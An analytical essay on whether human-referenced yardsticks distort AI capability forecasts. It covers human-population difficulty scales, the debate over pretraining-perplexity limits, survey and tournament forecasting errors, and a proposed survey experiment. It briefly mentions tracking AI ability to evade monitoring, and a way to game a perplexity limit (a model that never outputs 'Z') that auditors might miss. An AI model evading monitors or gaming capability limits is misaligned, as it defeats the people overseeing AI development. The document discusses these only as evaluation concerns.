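With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

No test has been given to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore took results from five sources, including international school tests and a large British health study, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would have done. The models had to allow for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

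To test the method, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them estimate the results of the full sample. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results on that test was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse. Estimating the whole world's results from those of 15-year-olds is a much larger extrapolation, and nobody has the true results to check it against.

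The estimates suggest that the original levels were not comparable. The best-fitting base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (roughly, the length of a task). About one person in 130 could then answer a level-3 knowledge question, but only about one in 33,000 could answer a question at level 3 for volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so higher levels were hardly any harder for people.

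After this correction, a system can be ranked within the human population separately for each ability. It might answer knowledge questions that only one person in 1,000 can answer and fail attention tasks that half of all people can do. Romero and colleagues therefore think "human-level" should describe a profile that covers the range of human performance on every scale, instead of a single point such as the average person or the expert. They found that current AI systems rank higher among people in knowledge than in other abilities.

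Romero and colleagues argue that defining a scale by human performance and then measuring people on it is not circular, just as one could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure both feet and tables. This is a good defense of the unit, but difficulty, unlike length, can depend on who is being tested, so a question that fewer people can answer is not necessarily harder for a machine. They also argue that human and AI errors are correlated once researchers find a good measure of difficulty. The scales could give forecasters clear milestones, such as matching one person in 1,000 at monitoring their own thinking, but the paper includes no dates for them.

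### Perplexity

The choice of measure became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommended measuring how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

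Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, researchers show the model n tokens of text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92, and one that gave each one 50% would score 0.69. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

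OpenAI tested its models on part of its own source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five to six months at the newer rate, and in three to four years at the older one. A forecast therefore depends on whether the recent acceleration is real and lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz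 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers then train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model gains at this stage.

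Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses the same method with some of the company's internal benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

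GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 152 and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. Anyone who had based a forecast on loss alone in 2023 would have expected almost no progress.

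Kaplan also objected that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains or tests a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. One such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would satisfy any minimum set on perplexity. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

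His third objection was that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances after pretraining and proposed using it alongside other measures. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on perplexity because it would slow development somewhat and companies could add further limits later. But they warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

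### What does a score mean?

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's ability relative to people, but perplexity is a poor way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. AI passed people on this measure long before it could do most of their work, so its lead does not show how hard AI would be to control.

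The less a measure refers to people, the harder it is to say what a score means for work or safety. An employer can understand a two-hour task, but she cannot interpret a loss of 0.70 until somebody finds out what models at that level can do. Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced such mathematics. When the figures appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

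The ECI has the same weakness in a milder form. Its trend can be used to estimate when a model will reach a score of 180, but not whether that model could replace an analyst. The two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that fell short of the standard for employees in Hong's test. Epoch AI has to keep testing new models against that human standard to learn what score would be enough.

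Anthropic's alternative to a single limit also relies on human reference points. According to oaoage, the company wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring depends on how good the monitors are, and a speedup is measured against a starting pace, which human researchers set.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much people achieve together with AI. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse because people find its errors harder to predict. A score for the AI alone cannot show this, whatever unit it uses. But tests with human partners are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues would reserve the full version mainly for systems close to release.

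## How much forecast error comes from the human yardstick?

Nobody has run an experiment that compares forecasts of the same event made with and without a human yardstick. The closest is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts put two versions of a question about human-level AI to different, randomly chosen groups of researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the year by which each group's combined forecast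 reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation better. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the one for tasks. If both 2023 forecasts refer to the same event, their errors add up to at least 69 years, so at least one is wrong by 34 years or more.

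*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between tasks and occupations is present in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the statistics. Among respondents who named the number of years until the chance reached 50%, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Others gave the chance for a fixed number of years, and their median was 50% for all tasks within 40 years but only 10% for all occupations within 50 years.

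Grace and her colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Sarma's group at RAND attributes part of the gap to deployment, an explanation that requires respondents to have ignored the instruction about adoption.

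Another possible cause is that the occupation group had to consider particular jobs first. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have pushed their dates later. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 24 years, but expected a solution to a single famous mathematics problem to take 27 years. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since human workers hadn't solved the problem either, but they suggest that people give later dates when they have a specific difficulty in mind.

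When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare practitioners and technicians (56). This order is consistent with an assumption that machines will struggle longest with work that people find intellectually demanding. But it may also reflect that the respondents were AI researchers, who know the complications of their own work better than those of a plumber's job.

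The gap is large, but it can't show how much error a human yardstick adds, because both versions of the question compare machines with human workers. It does show how much a date for human-level AI can depend on wording. Another wording change in the same survey, unrelated to the human comparison, doubled the forecast. Human-level performance on all tasks was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. Anyone who attributes ten or twenty years of error to the human comparison first has to rule out wording effects of this size.

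Readers have mostly seen only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported either date, and six of those seven gave only the date for tasks. When he treated the two questions as versions of one and combined the answers, the median was 2073.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts that have come due are better evidence of forecast error than predicted dates for human-level AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events). By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

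| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, superforecasters by more than experts. Both gave their lowest probability to the olympiad result, the only one of the four whose target was a human award. A forecaster who thinks of how few people ever win a gold medal could easily conclude that machines were decades away from one.

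Still, the olympiad differs from the other three in more than its human target. Its problems are new each year, and contestants must write complete proofs. The other three were benchmarks with past scores that forecasters could extrapolate. The low probability may therefore reflect the lack of a trend. Or it may reflect a correct belief that proofs are harder than short answers, combined with an underestimate of how fast AI was improving in general.

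### Open problems in mathematics

The largest error yet measurable in years also concerns mathematics. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected a machine to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. A similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

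OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that its agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute expertise on the subject. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof is machine-verified. The median forecast from December 2024 was 28 years too late.

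Human projection could explain a large part of this error. Nobody had a measure of how hard the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, would be for a machine, but everyone knew that the best mathematicians had failed to solve it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. They assumed that machines would solve the problems hardest for humans only when they were close to surpassing people in general.

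Other forecasters expected mathematical progress sooner. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 report on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This implies that the chance reaches 50% before 2040, at least 14 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2054. Part of the difference must come from the panel's question being easier, since it also counted substantial help from AI. But both groups had the same famous problems in mind, so a human sense of how hard those problems are cannot by itself determine the 2054 date.

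Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave the event only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he was wrong for two reasons. He didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, as fast as it did, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having new insights. The first reason is an ordinary underestimate of a trend. The second may come from observing humans, since many people who do brilliantly on exams never produce original research.

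### Benchmarks with a visible trend

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI helped analyze the answers of the 421 participants.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
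| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, so some respondents had higher scores to start from than the table shows.

RE-Bench uses a human scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. Forecasters had to predict whether machines would pass the experts within a year and by how much, and they were almost exactly right. A human yardstick therefore does not make a forecast inaccurate when the forecaster has earlier scores to extrapolate from.

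The FrontierMath forecast and the 2054 date for open problems were both predictions about mathematics from about the same time, but the first was right to within a percentage point and the second was 28 years too late. The FrontierMath forecasters had a current score and had to predict only a year ahead. The researchers forecasting open problems had no score, so they had to judge the difficulty of the problems themselves, with little to guide them except human experience.

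The AI Digest respondents were also more optimistic than the AI Impacts researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, while the researchers had given even odds of this happening by 2047. Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them sooner, which suggests that optimism alone does not explain why the group did well on FrontierMath.

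The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found that some cited the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Cybench's tasks come from professional contests, so these respondents may well have meant that the tasks were hard for people. If so, this is a rare case in which forecasters' own reasoning shows them using the human yardstick, and their forecast was too low. But other respondents expected companies not to publish high scores, to avoid drawing attention to their models' ability to attack computers. The error therefore has at least two causes, and Epoch AI's account of them is a guess based on a small number of explanations.

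### The expert panel and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made benchmark forecasts that were much too low. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

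In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

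These forecasts are close to what the original METR trend gives. With a doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours on April 20 becomes

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

at the end of December. With a doubling every four months, as later measurements suggested, it becomes 6.4 hours. The panelists' error can therefore be explained by their using, or happening to match, an out-of-date rate of growth. The human unit of measurement is the same in both calculations and has no effect on the difference.

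The panel also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Starting from 1.5 hours, it would get there in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months. If it instead grew linearly, at the rate in the superforecasters' forecast for 2026, it would get there in the summer of 2028. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, which fits linear growth. The experts' median was 2030, later than even linear growth would give, so they must have expected growth to slow sharply, unless many of them answered the two questions without comparing them.

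### Revenue and climate technology

AI companies' revenue is a useful test because it is measured in dollars rather than against human ability. The AI Digest respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date for OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion. The old starting figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimating growth made it too low by another factor of 1.39, so each accounts for about half of the error.

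If forecasters can be wrong by a factor of almost two in one year when they aren't comparing AI with humans, an equally large error about AI's abilities doesn't prove anthropocentric bias. Revenue surprised forecasters again in 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had learned from earlier underestimates and forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, but now thinks this may be too high.

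The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

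### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward machines far more capable than people. It repeatedly describes AI systems in human terms. In the scenario, the systems of 2025 "function more like employees", and later ones take over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take a year takes 18.5 months, and at 75% it takes 16. Todd, using a later update, puts the pace at 70–90%, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, though still somewhat too fast.

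So a forecast that made many human comparisons was too early, while most surveys were too late. The comparisons don't seem to explain this error either. In one of its clearest misses, the forecast predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. In another, it predicted that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion several months before it did. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Only one of the main shortfalls directly involved people. Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up human researchers in early 2025, so their forecast started from too high a level.

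The scenario also described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which isn't the same as a median forecast. If delays of many years are possible but AI cannot arrive before today, the most likely date is earlier than the median. This is part of why the scenario looks too early when compared with what happened.

### Rival explanations

Forecasters might simply expect little to change, which would explain why the panel's experts expected time horizons to grow so slowly after 2026. But the AI Digest respondents predicted that the FrontierMath score would rise from 2% to 40% in a year, and the tournament's participants predicted too much change in climate technology. Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

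A more specific mistake is to read exponential growth as linear, and Todd admits to a version of it. He had not fully appreciated that progress that raises a benchmark score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, rather than 12%. He also placed many forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts then became more accurate. One person's account of his own improvement is limited evidence, but he could fix this kind of error without changing the human yardstick.

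Linear thinking cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the people who underestimated AI revenue wrote that it would double or triple each year, which is exponential growth at too low a rate. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Computing power also grows exponentially, so people who always flatten exponential curves would have underestimated it too.

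The Metaculus result is some of the better evidence that forecasters find AI's abilities particularly hard to predict. Anthropocentric bias could explain it, since people compare AI's abilities with their own. It could be explained equally well by forecasters assuming that future AI will have the same weaknesses as present AI, which Erdil blames for many bad forecasts. The two explanations are hard to separate because a forecaster who notices that a model can't write proofs may think both that proofs are hard for people and that models of this kind will never write them.

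Forecasts for open mathematics problems provide a little evidence on this question. AI became much better at mathematics between the surveys of 2023 and December 2024. Researchers who based their forecasts on current systems should have moved the date earlier, but it moved later, from 2050 to about 2054. If they were judging the problems by how long people had failed to solve them, better models would have made less difference. Respondents may also put such an event roughly 30 years away whenever they are asked, much as some old predictions always placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The samples and calculations may also differ enough to produce a four-year change.

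Unclear definitions matter a great deal for human-level AI, as the gap between tasks and occupations shows. But they cannot explain the errors in mathematics, because everyone agrees on what an olympiad gold medal is and whether somebody has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. On the expert panel, where everyone answers identical questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

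Incentives would produce errors in both directions. Heads of AI companies benefit from excitement about their products, and Todd found that they were the main group whose forecasts were too early. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The researchers and superforecasters, who had no product to sell, made much larger errors. Company heads also see unreleased models, so their relative accuracy may come from better information that partly offsets a tendency to exaggerate.

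Critics can also have an incentive to protect a reputation for skepticism. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Nobody can tell from one remark whether a critic is protecting a reputation or sincerely mistaken. The Metaculus tournament paid for accuracy, and its participants still underestimated benchmark scores, so a lack of reward for accuracy is unlikely to be the main cause of underestimation.

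### How much the yardstick can explain

The error that a yardstick adds to a forecast cannot be larger than the forecast's total error. The total error is therefore an upper limit, even when nobody recorded a forecast without the yardstick. This applies to forecasts of scores as well as dates.

The human yardstick accounts for at most 0.03 points of the forecast error on RE-Bench, where experts score 1. On Cybench it accounts for at most 20 percentage points, some of which probably came from the expectation that companies would hide their scores. A slightly outdated growth rate reproduces the panel's time-horizon forecasts, so the yardstick isn't needed to explain them. It added no error to the revenue forecasts, because nobody measured revenue against people. Human yardsticks have therefore added little detectable error to forecasts that look about a year ahead and have past scores to extend.

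For open mathematics problems, human projection could account for at most 28 years of forecast error. It probably accounts for a substantial part of that, because human failure was the main evidence that the problems were hard. But the expert panel's forecast for similar problems was at least 14 years earlier, so much of the 28 years depends on who answers and on the exact question. There is no firm minimum for human projection's share, because a researcher who had never thought about human mathematicians would still have had no trend to extend and might have guessed a date just as late.

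Forecasts of human-level AI could contain the largest errors, but nobody can score them yet. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts gave a median of 2050, and superforecasters 2047, for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks, assuming it arrives this century. If such AI arrives in 2030, the experts' median will have been 20 years too late, but it will still be unclear how much of the error came from comparing machines with people.

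### An experiment that would settle it

AI Impacts already has most of what a proper test would need. Its *FAQ* says it assigns versions of a question at random and tests them on people who think aloud as they answer. Its 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A new survey could describe each task in two ways that refer to the same event. One group would forecast when AI will "win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad", and the other when it will score at least 35 out of 42 on six new problems that require written proofs. Half of each group would also see a chart of past AI results.

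With 250 people per task, each of the four combinations of wording and chart would have about 62. If forecasts in human terms were less accurate even among people who saw the chart, the human wording would be the cause. If they were less accurate only among people who didn't see the chart, the remedy would be to publish more data. If the chart improved everyone's forecasts and the wording made no difference, there would be little reason to attribute any of the error to the human yardstick.

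The number of tasks matters more than the number of people. If AI solves one problem unexpectedly early, all 250 people who forecast that problem will be wrong in the same direction, and adding another thousand forecasters would not help. Researchers would need dozens of tasks whose forecasts can be checked within a year or two, including some that are easy for people and hard for machines, so that errors in both directions could show up.

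An easier test could use forecasts that already exist. The expert panel's 2025 report drew on 1.7 million words of participants' explanations for their answers. Researchers could mark the explanations that appeal to how hard something is for people, without knowing how the forecasts turned out, and then compare the accuracy of those forecasts with that of trend-based forecasts for the same question. People who reason differently may also differ in knowledge, so this test would not replace random assignment.
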